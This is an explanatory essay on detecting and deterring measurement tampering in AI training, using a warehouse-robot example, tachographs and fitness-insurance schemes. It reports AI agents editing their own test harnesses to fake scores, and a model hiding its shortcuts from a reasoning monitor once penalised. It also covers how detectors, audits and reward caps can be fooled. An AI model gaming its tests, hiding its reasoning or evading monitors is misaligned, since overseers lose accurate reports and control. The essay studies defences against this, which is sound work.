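The benchmark assumes several measurements that are reliable unless someone tampers with them. One objection is that nobody can build such measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI systems to do. Three sensors can show that a diamond is in a vault, but not that a legal strategy is wise or that a scientific idea is worth pursuing.

Roger and colleagues argue that the approach would still cover a great many tasks. If an AI system ran a power plant, for example, the worst everyday failures would be concrete and would show up soon, such as hacking the electricity meters, or buying electricity and reselling it instead of generating any. They argue that for many tasks, information about such short-term outcomes is enough to prevent most failures whose harm builds up gradually. They concede that this information wouldn't be enough for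 AI safety research if people can recognise good work only once the whole problem has been solved.

*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* also presents the narrower scope as an advantage. Weak-to-strong generalization is the general problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The team accepts that solving the general problem would be more valuable but thinks the special case is more likely to work. One reason is that tampering can partially fail and leave evidence, while the general problem offers nothing comparable.

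A single action that does irreversible damage is a harder case, because measurements taken afterwards come too late. The predictor could help because it needs only a description of the planned action, so the warehouse could check a movement before the robot makes it. Roger and colleagues don't claim to know whether such a check could ever be reliable enough for very dangerous actions.

The disagreement is partly about which tasks count as important, which no experiment will settle. But the benchmark's results suggest that redundant measurements aren't always enough. The code dataset had more measurements per case than the vault, and the probe still failed because honest mistakes also made the tests disagree. The approach needs measurements that rarely disagree unless somebody has tampered.

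The warehouse doesn't quite meet this condition. Its camera and scale will disagree whenever a product's listed weight is wrong, and a probe trained on those cases would learn to recognise the product. The company could get better examples by weighing each suspicious box again with the robot's arm out of reach. If the scale showed 1,550 grams before and 1,250 after, the arm probably caused the difference. This wouldn't help with the lid, which only one camera can see, so the company would have to install the side camera or light beam before it could collect any examples for the lid.

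## Random audits and what to do after an alarm

An audit is a slower, more reliable check of what really happened. A simple one is to weigh a box again with the robot's arm out of reach. An inspector who opens the box can also check the goods and the lid. The warehouse can't practically open every box, but it may not have to if it picks boxes at random and penalizes the robot heavily for a failed audit.

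### How rare an audit can be

Let $g$ be the gain from tampering that nobody notices. An audit exposes the tampering with probability $q$, and exposure costs the gain plus a penalty $F$. On average, tampering then earns

$$(1-q)\,g - qF,$$

which is negative if

$$q > \frac{g}{g+F}.$$

With a gain of $g=1$ and a penalty of $F=9$, tampering isn't worthwhile once the chance of exposure exceeds 10%. If inspectors recognise only 80% of the falsified boxes they open, they have to open 12.5% of all boxes to reach 10%. Without a penalty the threshold is 100%, because a tamperer who is caught loses only the gain, so trying is worthwhile unless exposure is certain.

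This compares tampering with doing nothing. If honest work earns $h$ on average instead, tampering is the worse choice once $q$ exceeds $(g-h)/(g+F)$. The threshold falls to 1% for a robot that packs nine boxes in ten, and to 9.5% for a beginner that manages one in twenty.

A robot learns only from penalties it has received, so the threat of an audit doesn't deter it in advance the way a fine can deter a driver. If audits expose 10% of falsified boxes, there is a 35% chance that they miss all of the robot's first ten, and training reinforces the trick each time. The penalties outweigh the rewards for undetected falsification only over many attempts.

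### Paying the truth on average

The warehouse can calculate the right penalty instead of guessing it. Let $m$ be the measured value of an attempt and $y$ the value an audit would find. The program pays $m$, and in a random share $p$ of cases it audits the box and adds a correction:

$$R = m + \frac{A}{p}\,(y-m)$$

$A$ is 1 if there is an audit and 0 otherwise. Since $A$ averages $p$, the expected reward is

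$$m + \frac{p}{p}\,(y-m) = y,$$

whatever the sensors show. Survey statisticians call this kind of correction a difference estimator.

Suppose a box is open but looks closed, so that $m=1$ and $y=0$, and let $p=0.1$. The robot gets 1 without an audit and $1 + (0-1)/0.1 = -9$ with one. The average is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-9) = 0$. In the deterrence formula, a penalty of 9 is the break-even point for a 10% chance of exposure. Tampering earns nothing on average, so any honest success is better.

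The correction can also raise the robot's reward. If the camera mistakes a properly closed box for an open one, the robot gets 0 without an audit and 10 with one, which averages to the correct reward of 1. A plain penalty for tampering would not fix this error.

The price is noise. For a given attempt, the audits add a variance of

$$(y-m)^2\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

| Share of boxes audited | Reward for a false success, no audit | Reward for a false success, audit | Added variance |
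|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | −9 | 9 |
| 1% | 1 | −99 | 99 |

Accurate readings add no variance, because their correction is zero. If 1% of readings are wrong and the warehouse audits 10% of boxes, the average added variance is only 0.09, compared with a variance of 0.21 in the reward of a robot that succeeds three times in ten. But this noise is concentrated in the tampered readings. After 100 false successes, their average reward will typically still be off by about 0.3, as much as that robot earns per attempt without tampering. Getting the error down to 0.1 takes about 900 false successes.

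An engineer could accidentally defeat this scheme by clipping rewards to a fixed range, as training programs often do to keep learning stable. If the range is −1 to 1, the −9 penalty becomes −1, a false success earns 0.8 on average, and the system again has an incentive to tamper.

### What the audits must get right

The proof that the expected reward is $y$ needs the choice of boxes to be independent of anything the robot can respond to. If the robot tampers only when the chance of an audit is $p'$, but the program still divides by $p$, the average reward for a false success is

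$$1 - \frac{p'}{p}.$$

Suppose inspectors audit 10% of boxes overall but only 5% at night. A robot that tampers only at night earns half a point on average for each box it tampers with. If it can recognise an inspector's footsteps and stops tampering when it hears them, it earns the full point. The computer should therefore wait until a box has left the robot's reach before drawing the random number that decides whether to audit it.

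The chance of an audit can differ between boxes, provided it is never zero and the program divides by the chance that applied to each box. The warehouse can therefore combine audits with its detector. If inspectors open all 288 boxes that the detector flags in 10,000, and a random 5% of the others, they open about 774. Spreading the same number of audits evenly would add about six times as much variance. The random 5% also covers any trick that the detector always misses, so such a trick earns nothing on average.

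The audits must also be hard to fool, because the robot learns to do whatever gets the best audit results on average. A robot that packs three boxes in ten earns 0.3 per box by working honestly, but a trick that fools the inspectors 40% of the time earns it 0.4. The simulated hand that hovered in front of the object fooled human judges in this way. An inspector who lifts the goods out is harder to fool than one who looks at a photograph.

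An audit can also check things the sensors don't measure. If the inspectors give no credit for a box with tins on top of the eggs, the corrected reward discourages packing boxes that way, even though this is specification gaming rather than tampering and every sensor reading was accurate.

### What 300 clean audits prove

Audits also show how common tampering is. If a share $r$ of boxes are falsified, the chance that $n$ random audits find none of them is

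$$(1-r)^n.$$

For $r = 1\%$ and $n = 300$, the chance that every audit is clean is 4.9%. After 300 clean audits, the warehouse can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. For any large $n$ with no falsified boxes, this upper limit is roughly $3/n$. If one of the 300 audited boxes is falsified, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

A limit of 1% still allows 10,000 falsified boxes in a million. If the true rate were one in 1,000, 300 audits would have a 74% chance of finding nothing. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean audits. The result also applies only to the version of the robot that packed those boxes, because further training could teach it a new way to falsify boxes.

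The boxes must be a random sample, too. Audits of flagged boxes say little about the rest, and most real inspections are targeted.

### Choosing which lorries to stop

Smart tachographs have an antenna near the windscreen that lets officers screen passing lorries. An officer aims a reader from the roadside or from another vehicle, and the tachograph sends 19 pieces of data by short-range radio. According to the European Commission's rules for the device, these include any motion conflict in the last ten days, sensor faults, the latest attempt to breach the unit's security and the dates of the last two calibrations. The data don't identify the driver.

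The unit also sends the current speed and whether it is recording driving or another activity, and it updates this data every 60 seconds. If this had existed when inspectors found a magnet near the M62, they could have used a reader to spot a moving lorry whose tachograph recorded no driving.

The rules describe the system as a "pre-filter" for choosing vehicles, and the law forbids automatic fines based on the signal, so an officer has to stop the lorry and inspect it. Deliberately covering the antenna is itself a violation, because otherwise a driver with something to hide would be safest sending no signal. Insurers can address the same problem by charging extra for missing data.

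Screening lets a few officers watch many more lorries. Davide Leone of the Florence traffic police told an Italian transport website that his officers now analyse dozens of vehicles in the time they once needed to check one, according to Trans.iNFO. But Trans.iNFO also reports that in September 2024 the Hungarian police had no readers, and Lithuania expected its equipment early the following year.

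The results so far don't show how much better screening is than random stops. The Bulgarian Ministry of Transport's *Road Transport Administration Begins Remote Tachograph Monitoring Using New Devices* (2026) covers two days of inspections with the country's first seven antennas. Inspectors examined 108 lorries and buses and found 27 violations, 15 of them related to tachographs and working hours. Some drivers had no card in the tachograph, and at least one was using another driver's card. The ministry concludes that the antennas make inspections significantly more effective, but it gives no violation rate for randomly stopped vehicles for comparison.

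A larger operation took place in 13 EU countries in November 2025. The European Labour Authority's *Inspection innovations used during road transport inspections* reports 368 vehicles checked, 376 infringements and 56 checks that found nothing wrong. Officers used remote readers in some inspections. In Germany, technical experts found a complex manipulation device on a tachograph, and the authorities banned the lorry from the road until someone paid a €30,000 deposit, equal to the expected fine.

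The size of that fine makes a large difference. If an illegal device is worth €100 a day, a €30,000 fine deters its use once the daily chance of exposure exceeds about one in 300. The driver near the M62 paid £200, a penalty that would deter someone who gains £100 a day only if the daily chance of exposure were above one in three.

Some random checks should stay, even though the Bulgarian ministry presents screening as a way to reduce them. The antenna mostly transmits what the tachograph has already detected. If a sensor understates the speed by a little less than the alarm limit, it produces no motion conflict, and the screening shows no sign of tampering. The authorities can find out how many such lorries there are only through random stops.

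### Checking old records

An audit can also happen months later if someone has kept the data. Glennen, in *Insure the Box uses telematics to identify £500,000 fraud*, describes how a British insurer used recordings from its customers' cars to disprove 31 claims, worth about £500,000 in total, about seven accidents over five months. The insurer used the data in court to prove where and when the accidents happened and how severe they were.

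In one case, two people who said they were strangers claimed for an accident in Kent. The recording showed that one of the cars had stood for 20 minutes that day outside the address of the other person's business. They had also given a false location for the accident. Other investigations helped expose the fraud too.

In this case people had falsified the claims, and the sensor data was more reliable. The insurer had installed the boxes to set premiums, and a fraudster focused on the claim form may forget that the box records the car's position. Investigators can also use that recording to answer questions that nobody had thought of when it was made.

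The warehouse could keep signed video, weight readings and motor data for every box, including those it doesn't audit. When an inspector discovers a new trick, engineers can search the old recordings for it. An insurer that finds fraud later can refuse a claim or sue for its money, but the warehouse can't easily undo a reward's effect on a neural network, because later training has built on it. It would have to restore a version of the network saved before the trick appeared.

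### Agents that edit their own tests

Engineers face this problem with self-improving agents. Such an agent is a language model inside a harness, a program that calls the model, runs its tools, tests the results and records the scores. In each round, the agent proposes changes to its own harness and the system keeps the best-scoring versions, so a change that falsifies the score can survive as easily as a real improvement. In one illustration, two lines hidden among useful edits replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before the program saves it.

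Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, tested whether language models can find such edits. They had a model insert pairs of edits into recorded changes from three real systems. The edits in each pair had the same apparent purpose and location, but one was tampering and the other was harmless. An auditor then had to name the lines at fault.

| Auditor | Tampering edits found | Harmless edits flagged | Cost of the full test |
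|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

Luna cost less than half a cent per sample on the 1,801-sample test. At that price, an engineer can audit every change. If each tampering edit has a 75% chance of being caught, a penalty of a third of the agent's gain is about enough to deter it. But this assumes that Luna's misses are random. If Luna consistently misses one kind of edit, the agent can use it to cheat safely, and repeated selection will probably find it.

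Wang and colleagues then had Luna audit the published runs of four self-improving systems and of ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits its workspace rather than its harness.

| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings still present in the final best agent, on average |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Not known |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
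| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

Some of Luna's findings will be false alarms. If every round contained three harmless edits of the kind used in the test, Luna would flag about 18% of honest rounds, enough to account for AFlow's entire rate. Explaining the ADAS rate this way would take nearly 30 such edits per round, so false alarms are unlikely to account for all of the higher figures.

The definition of tampering is also broad and includes exceeding permissions, losing track of where a result came from and leaving out required parts of a test, whether or not the score went up. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned the evaluation of results, which is closest to sensor tampering. In DGM, 30% concerned the recording of results, the largest group the researchers highlight.

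In HyperAgents and DGM, changes found in the first ten rounds survived to the end of runs of 80 to 100 rounds, which is the most useful result for choosing a response. If an engineer noticed a false score in round 50 and deleted only that score, the edit that produced it would remain and later versions would inherit it.

### What each response teaches

When a detector raises an alarm, the warehouse can discard the attempt so that it has no effect on training. It can instead set the reward to 0, impose a penalty, or hold the reward until an inspector has opened the box.

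The training rule from the beginning shows how these differ. It changes an action's probability in proportion to the reward minus a recent average, here 0.3. The table assumes that the detector misses 10% of false readings and that each missed reading earns a reward of 1.

| Response to an alarm | Average push for tampering | Push for an honest success that raised a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the attempt | +0.07 | None |
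| Set the reward to 0 | −0.20 | −0.3 |
| Set the reward to −1 | −1.10 | −1.3 |
| Open the box and pay for the truth | −0.20 | +0.7 |

Discarding suspicious readings during training means that, of its tampering attempts, the robot learns only from those that go undetected. Nine in ten false readings have no effect, but the tenth reinforces tampering by 0.7, so tampering becomes more common. Discarding may still be the cautious choice for an insurer estimating average risk.

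Investigation has the best effect on honest work but costs the most. At a 1% base rate, more than two thirds of the boxes inspectors open would come from honest work. The warehouse can afford investigation more easily if the inspections also serve as audits.

A game company can ban a player who cheats. For a robot, the nearest equivalent is to stop the training run and go back to an earlier version. That removes both the learned trick and the reward, but the robot may learn the trick again if nobody repairs the camera or scale that made it possible. The earlier version also has no memory of what happened to the later one, so the rollback can't deter it the way losing an account, along with money and a record of past games, can deter a person.

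### Why some bans come late

If a ban arrives moments after someone starts using a new cheat, the cheat's developer can tell which change triggered it. The developer can then alter the cheat and try again, much as volunteers in the phone experiment learned from the beeps which way of shaking counted as walking.

Game companies therefore often wait and ban detected accounts in groups. If one test takes an hour and the ban is immediate, a cheat developer can make more than 300 changes in two weeks, each based on the last result. With a two-week delay, the developer completes one round in that time. The developer can get around part of the delay by testing many versions at once on different accounts, but every version then needs an account that the developer is willing to lose. A mass ban also hits users of many cheats on the same day, which makes it harder to work out what triggered the detector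 and when.

In the meantime, honest players have to compete against people the company already knows are cheating. The company also has to be confident that waiting won't drive the honest players away.

A delay has much less effect on an AI agent in training. The training program keeps a record of each attempt and applies a late penalty to that record, so the update changes exactly the movements that led to the penalty, and the agent doesn't have to work out what triggered it. A trick keeps earning rewards until the warehouse penalises it.

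To keep the agent from learning this, engineers have to keep a detector's results out of the reward entirely. They can still use the results to decide whether to stop a run and repair a sensor, but even this selects somewhat for robots that fool the detector. Suppose 10% of training runs produce an honest robot, 5% produce one that cheats and fools the separate detector, and 85% produce one that cheats and gets caught. If engineers restart until a run raises no alarm, the robot they keep has a one in three chance of being a cheat. That is much lower than the 90% chance without the detector, but still too high to assume that a robot is honest because it raised no alarm.

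### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. If the reasoning includes a plan to fake a test result, a monitor that reads it can raise an alarm even when the result looks perfect. But once a penalty depends on the reasoning, it becomes another reward sensor, and the model can gain by falsifying it.

This happened by accident at Google, where a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the company analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model to estimate the effect of such a penalty.

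During that run, words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Those the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Anyone who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

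In a similar run where the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The comparison doesn't show whether the penalty also prevented some shortcuts, because it covers only what the model wrote about them.

For the same reason, OpenAI recommends against strong training pressure on the reasoning of its most capable models. It found that this pressure can improve performance in the short run but doesn't eliminate all misbehaviour, and can lead a model to hide its intentions. How easily a model can hide them may depend on how well it controls what it writes. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

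Hiding the reasoning from the penalty may not be enough. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a penalty on the final answer alone can also make the reasoning less informative. A model that learns to write harmless-looking answers may start to write harmless-looking reasoning too. Also, because each part of a model's text depends on what came before, harmless-looking reasoning can make a harmless-looking answer more likely, and training then strengthens both. The paper's remedies, one for each effect, reduced the problem without giving up performance.

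### The case for penalties

Leaving tampering unpunished also has a drawback, because it can favor cheating early in training, when the robot has the most to gain from it. If an alarm only sets the reward to 0, a beginner that packs 5% of its boxes correctly earns 0.10 per attempt by tampering and 0.049 by working honestly. A small penalty of 0.1 per alarm lowers these to 0.01 and 0.047, so honest work earns more.

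The penalty should stay small if it depends on an alarm alone. With a penalty of 9 and a false alarm rate of 2%, the beginner would lose an average of 0.13 per honest attempt, so it would do better by standing still. Large penalties make sense only after an audit has confirmed the tampering.

Some penalties are also easier than others for an agent to avoid without becoming honest. A language model can easily stop mentioning a shortcut and still take it. If an inspector opens randomly chosen boxes, a robot has to put the right goods in the box and close the lid, unless it can fool the inspector. The Google run is therefore strong evidence against penalising what an agent writes about its work, but much weaker evidence against penalising what an audit finds in the work itself.

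The warehouse could use most of its audits to correct the reward and keep the results of a few hundred others, also chosen at random, out of the training program. If the robot learned to fool the kind of inspection that affects its reward, a more thorough inspection of the boxes in those other audits could still reveal the deception.

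## Limiting what a false reading can earn

Penalties deter only tampering that is detected, but the reward formula can also limit how much an AI system gains from undetected tampering. For the warehouse robot, this formula turns images and weights into a reward. Insurers that pay customers to exercise have to design a similar formula.

### A limit on paid steps

Vitality, a British insurer, gives members activity points for the steps their phone or watch records. A member gets 3 points for 7,000 steps in a day, 5 for 10,000 and 8 for 12,500. Members can earn at most 8 points a day and 40 a week. Workouts earn points too, but only the best tracked activity of the day counts. A visit to a partner gym can add 5 points within the daily limit.

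Vitality's *Fitness tracker offers* lists the same step levels as of April 2026, and they match Vitality's table from January 2023. Members aged 70 or over need only 5,000 steps for their first 3 points, and this exception now also covers members with a verified gap of at least five years between their real age and their "Vitality Age", an estimate based on their health.

A member who earns twelve points in a week gets two rewards, such as a half-price coffee and a half-price cinema ticket, according to Vitality's *Enjoy rewards for staying active* (2026). Further points still count towards the member's status in the scheme.

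If a machine shook a tracker 100 times a minute, day and night, and each shake counted as a step, the tracker would log 144,000 steps a day. If Vitality paid 8 points for every 12,500 steps without a limit, this would earn about 92 points a day, or 645 a week. Vitality actually caps the points at 8 a day and 40 a week, so the machine earns no more than an honest member who walks 12,500 steps on five days. The cap reduces the gain from tampering, but a member who does no exercise can still use the machine to earn the full 40 points.

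Honest members also lose some reward, since someone who walks 25,000 steps gets nothing for the second half. That matters little to an insurer that mainly wants inactive people to move, but it would matter to a company that wants its robot to pack as many boxes as possible.

### The last hundred steps

The cap does not address small falsifications just below a threshold. The table compares Vitality's rule with a proportional one that awards 8 points per 12,500 steps.

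| Real steps | False steps added | Points gained, Vitality's rule | Points gained, proportional | Points gained, proportional with a limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,900 | 100 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5,000 | 7,500 | 8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 8 | 64 | 4.8 |

Under Vitality's rule, a hundred false steps can earn 3 points, while a thousand can earn none. The hundred steps are also much harder to detect, because a tracker nobody has tampered with can easily be wrong by that much. The insurer could look for an unusual number of days that end just above 7,000 steps, but honest members who walk round the block to reach their target produce the same pattern.

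Vitality also stacks thresholds. Its *Enjoy rewards for staying active, week after week* describes two further rewards, on some plans, for earning 12 points a week four weeks in a row. If a member has met that target for three weeks and has 9 points and 6,900 steps on the last evening of the fourth, four rewards depend on the next 100 steps.

Most people would walk the remaining steps, since that takes about a minute. The incentive to fake a reading is greater when closing the gap honestly takes more work. A robot whose box is 60 grams too light would have to find out which item is missing and fetch it, whereas leaning on the scale takes a moment.

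### Paying less than the falsehood costs

Economists have studied such contracts in two main ways, according to Picard's *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud* (2025). In one, the insurer can verify a claim at some cost, as with an audit. In the other, the policyholder can falsify a claim at some cost, and the insurer chooses a payment rule that takes this into account.

If $w(y)$ is the payment for a measured result $y$, and making a true result $y$ look like $z$ costs $c(y,z)$, nobody gains from falsifying as long as

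$$w(z) - w(y) \le c(y,z)$$

for every pair of results. A payment that jumps at a threshold breaks this condition unless even the smallest falsification is expensive.

The classic analysis is *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989). In it, one person has an uncertain income and dislikes risk, while the other has a certain income and doesn't mind risk. Suppose the first is a farmer who harvests 100 sacks of grain in a good year and 60 in a bad one. With full insurance, the farmer pays the insurer 20 sacks in a good year, receives 20 in a bad one, and always ends up with 80. The farmer's net payment therefore rises by one sack for every extra sack harvested.

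But the farmer can hide grain. Even if hiding a sack wastes 0.4 of it, a fully insured farmer gains by hiding it, because each hidden sack reduces the payment by a whole sack. To remove this incentive, the insurer has to provide less insurance, letting the payment rise by only 0.4 sacks per extra sack. The farmer then pays 16 sacks more in a good year than in a bad one, instead of 40, and bears the other 24 sacks of variation.

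Lacker and Weinberg proved more generally that, for a broad class of falsification costs, the best contract that gives no reason to falsify pays a constant amount for the lowest results. Above that range, the payment rises with the result, but by less than one for one. They also found that the best contract overall may allow some falsification, except at the very highest results, because preventing all of it can cost more than it is worth.

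The warehouse could apply the same idea to the weight check. A box within 50 grams of its listed weight now earns a full point and any other box earns nothing, so falsifying the reading by 10 grams can add a whole point. If the reward instead fell steadily from 1 for a box 20 grams off to 0 for a box 120 grams off, each falsified gram would add at most 0.01 points.

The gradual reward works well with the running sum, which adds up small errors and limits undetected falsification to about 5,050 grams per 1,000 boxes. Falsifying that much earns at most about 50 points with the gradual reward, but could earn 505 with the sharp threshold if 505 boxes were each 10 grams too light to pass. The disadvantage of the gradual reward is that a box with a wrong product 60 grams lighter than the right one now earns 0.6 points instead of nothing.

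An engineer also can't assume that the trouble of tampering will deter a robot as it might a person. A farmer who hides grain has to do the work and worry about being found out. A robot that leans on the scale loses only the time in which it could have earned other rewards, unless the reward program penalizes something else, such as energy use.

### Discovery's stricter rules

An insurer can also keep the payments the same and make false results harder to produce. Discovery tried this in South Africa in 2016. Its Active Rewards programme set members a weekly points goal, and those who kept reaching it could get free smoothies and up to 100% off their gym fees or Apple Watch instalments. The Citizen's *Vitality Active Rewards* reports more than 160,000 activations, two to three times what the company expected. Discovery changed the points rules on 1 January, then changed them again on 2 April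 to reduce "gaming and abuse".

Members could no longer upload their own race results, which now had to come directly from the companies that timed the races. Discovery also stopped accepting workouts from Strava, an app for cyclists and runners. Shrey Viranna, the head of Discovery Vitality, told htxt.africa that Strava let users report their own activities and import data from other apps, and that its data often failed to arrive. Discovery stopped accepting Fitbit's heart-rate data because Fitbit sent only the time spent in each heart-rate zone, and Discovery needed the average for a workout. It still accepted Fitbit's step counts.

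The third change raised the average heart rate needed to earn 300 points for a 35-minute run. The requirement had been above 70% of the maximum for the runner's age. It was now at least 80%, and speed alone no longer earned these points.

The Citizen's reporter applied the new rules to a week of their own training. A race and three shorter runs had earned 3,900 points. The same runs would have earned 1,800 under the new rules if the timing company submitted the race result, and 900 if it didn't.

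Members complained that Discovery kept changing the goals. Some had signed up for an Apple Watch because the old goals looked achievable, and could now face payments of up to 308 rand a month. Others threatened to cancel their membership or take legal action, and some suspected that the company just wanted to save money.

Viranna denied this and argued that Discovery benefits financially when members become healthier, so it had no reason to discourage them. He called the new heart-rate levels more clinically relevant and the change a "gentle nudge". The company offered some members lower goals while they adapted. He believed most members were honest, but said the company was seeing more abuse of inaccurate data than ever. He gave no figures, so it is hard to judge whether the abuse justified the burden on honest members.

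The changes also differ in how well they serve their purpose. A timing company measures the race independently and gains nothing from a member's points. Raising the heart-rate requirement doesn't help verify a reading, because anyone who can fake 133 beats a minute can probably fake 152, and it makes honest runners run harder.

A stricter standard can increase the incentive to tamper. With the warehouse's detector, a robot that packs 30% of its boxes correctly earns more reward by working honestly than by tampering. If the company narrows the weight tolerance and that rate falls to 8%, the same robot with the same detector earns more by tampering.

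In Britain, Vitality's *Activity tracking apps* now rules out manual entries and data from unapproved apps. This stops members from entering a run they never took, but an approved tracker attached to a dog still counts the dog's steps.

### When the data are missing

A driver can also avoid a bad measurement by preventing the trip from being recorded. If a missing trip counts as an average one, the driver gains by unplugging the insurer's device before every trip likely to be worse than average. The incentive disappears completely only if a missing trip counts as badly as the worst recorded one, but then an honest driver with a loose plug also gets the worst score.

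Progressive's *Snapshot® Plug-in Device Terms and Conditions* (2022) sets different consequences for inadequate data depending on the apparent cause. The device records when someone plugs it in or unplugs it. If it wasn't connected for long enough, the driver may lose the discount for taking part. In some states, a driver whose data are still insufficient at the second renewal may have to leave the programme and pay a surcharge. If the pattern of disconnections suggests that the recorded driving isn't representative, the driver may lose the discount, and in some states pay a surcharge, without first getting more time to supply data. Technical faults can also prevent a discount based on the data, but they don't affect future participation.

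One loophole in the rules lets drivers withdraw a poor early result. They can view reports on their own driving online, and those who leave within 45 days of enrolling face no consequences from what the device recorded. After 45 days, Progressive uses the score if it has enough data.

The simplest rule for the warehouse robot is to give a missing camera image the same reward as a failed box. If the reward program discarded attempts with missing images, the robot could avoid the negative push for a failure by blocking the camera after dropping a jar. Giving a missing image a reward of 0 is safe only if 0 is the lowest possible reward. If a failed box earned −1, the robot would gain a point each time it blocked the camera after a failure. The rule reduces the reward for honest work only slightly if the camera is reliable. With genuine faults in 1% of images, the robot loses 1% of its honest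 reward.

### Capping an AI agent's reward

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed capping an AI agent's reward as one of several possible defences. A cap can remove the incentive to use strategies that rarely succeed but bring enormous rewards when they do. If one attempt in a thousand makes a faulty scale report 10,000 points, that trick earns an average of 10 points per attempt, far more than honest packing. With a cap of 1 point, it earns an average of 0.001. The paper also points out that a cap can't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes so that it sees no dirt, because that earns only the ordinary reward for a clean room.

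Nor does a cap refute Africa and Ting's proof that tampering beats honest work, which already assumes that no reward exceeds 1.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also warns that a cap on each step may not be enough. If packing a box takes 15.6 seconds and faking one takes 2, as before, an hour of packing with nine successes in ten earns about 208 points and an hour of faking earns 1,800, even though each box earns at most 1 point. A cap of 230 points an hour, the most that perfect packing could earn, removes nearly all of the difference. A cap of 150 removes the rest, but it also gives the robot no reason to pack more than 150 boxes an hour, so the company loses about 28% of its output. An agent that discounts later rewards would still prefer faking, because it would reach the cap of 150 in five minutes.

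A cap is more useful when combined with audits. If a false success earns at most 1 and the audit penalty is 9, a chance of exposure just above 1% is enough to deter a robot that packs nine boxes in ten from tampering. If a false success could earn 10, the chance would have to exceed 48%.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that lowering the ceiling on a language model's reward substantially reduced reward hacking. The model earned less reward, but its answers won more often in comparisons with other answers. The paper recommends a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Another model scored the answers, so these experiments tested exploitation of a scoring model rather than of a sensor.

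*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) confirmed that a plain cap reduces reward hacking, but also found that it treats excellent answers the same as acceptable ones. The results were sometimes worse than with no cap at all. One alternative in the paper's tests replaces the hard limit $B$ with a smooth curve,

$$r' = \frac{B}{1+e^{-\alpha(r-m)}},$$

where $r$ is the original score, $m$ the average score of a sample of answers, and $\alpha$ sets the steepness. A better score always earns a little more, so the differences don't vanish. But the curve is steepest near $m$, where its slope is $\alpha B/4$. If $\alpha$ is large, a small falsification near the average pays nearly as well as one just below Vitality's 7,000 steps.

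### Choosing at random among good results

An engineer can limit how hard the agent optimises its reward instead of changing the reward itself. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to do so. It calls two reward functions unhackable if an agent can never do better on one while doing worse on the other. When an agent may use any policy, this holds only in trivial cases. The paper concludes that preventing reward hacking means restricting the possible policies, limiting optimisation, or not relying on reward functions at all.

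*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward can differ from the true one. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. The robot can't use its rewards alone to distinguish this world from one in which showering really is good and the reward for baking cakes is false.

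Their proof that no agent can solve the general problem pairs every world with a mirror world that has the same observed rewards, but where each true reward $r$ is replaced by $1-r$. The agent behaves identically in both, so its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, and it can't do well in both. Any agent's worst-case shortfall from the best possible result is at least half that of the worst agent.

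Progress therefore requires assumptions about what can be false. Suppose there are $N$ situations, the agent can reach any of them and stay there, and at most $q$ give false rewards. Suppose also that at least a share $1-\delta$ of the situations have a true reward of $\delta$ or more. An agent that always picks the highest observed reward can still get almost no true reward, because that observation may be false. An agent that tries to infer the true rewards from the observed ones can do just as badly.

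Quantilisation, an idea from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, does better. The agent chooses at random among all situations whose observed reward is at least $\delta$. There are at least $(1-\delta)N$ of these and at most $q$ are false, so the average true reward is at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)N}\right).$$

A low $\delta$ lets in mediocre situations, while a high one leaves few situations with accurate readings among the false ones. The best choice is $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/N}$, which guarantees an average true reward of at least $(1-\sqrt{q/N})^2$. This is about 0.94 out of 1 if 0.1% of situations are false, and 0.81 if 1% are.

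Random choice lowers the agent's average reward even when every reading is accurate. If the true rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $\delta$ is 0.9, the agent earns 0.95 on average instead of 1. In a boat-racing game, an agent circled in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. This earned only about 20% more than winning, so Everitt and colleagues estimate that a quantilising agent would have to give up about 20% of its observed reward to choose from many winning strategies.

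They also tested the idea on a small grid with one false tile and up to four good tiles. The false tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and the good tiles were worth 0.9 each. The table gives average rewards per step over 100 runs of a million steps. Q-learning is a standard method that trains an agent to maximize the reward it observes.
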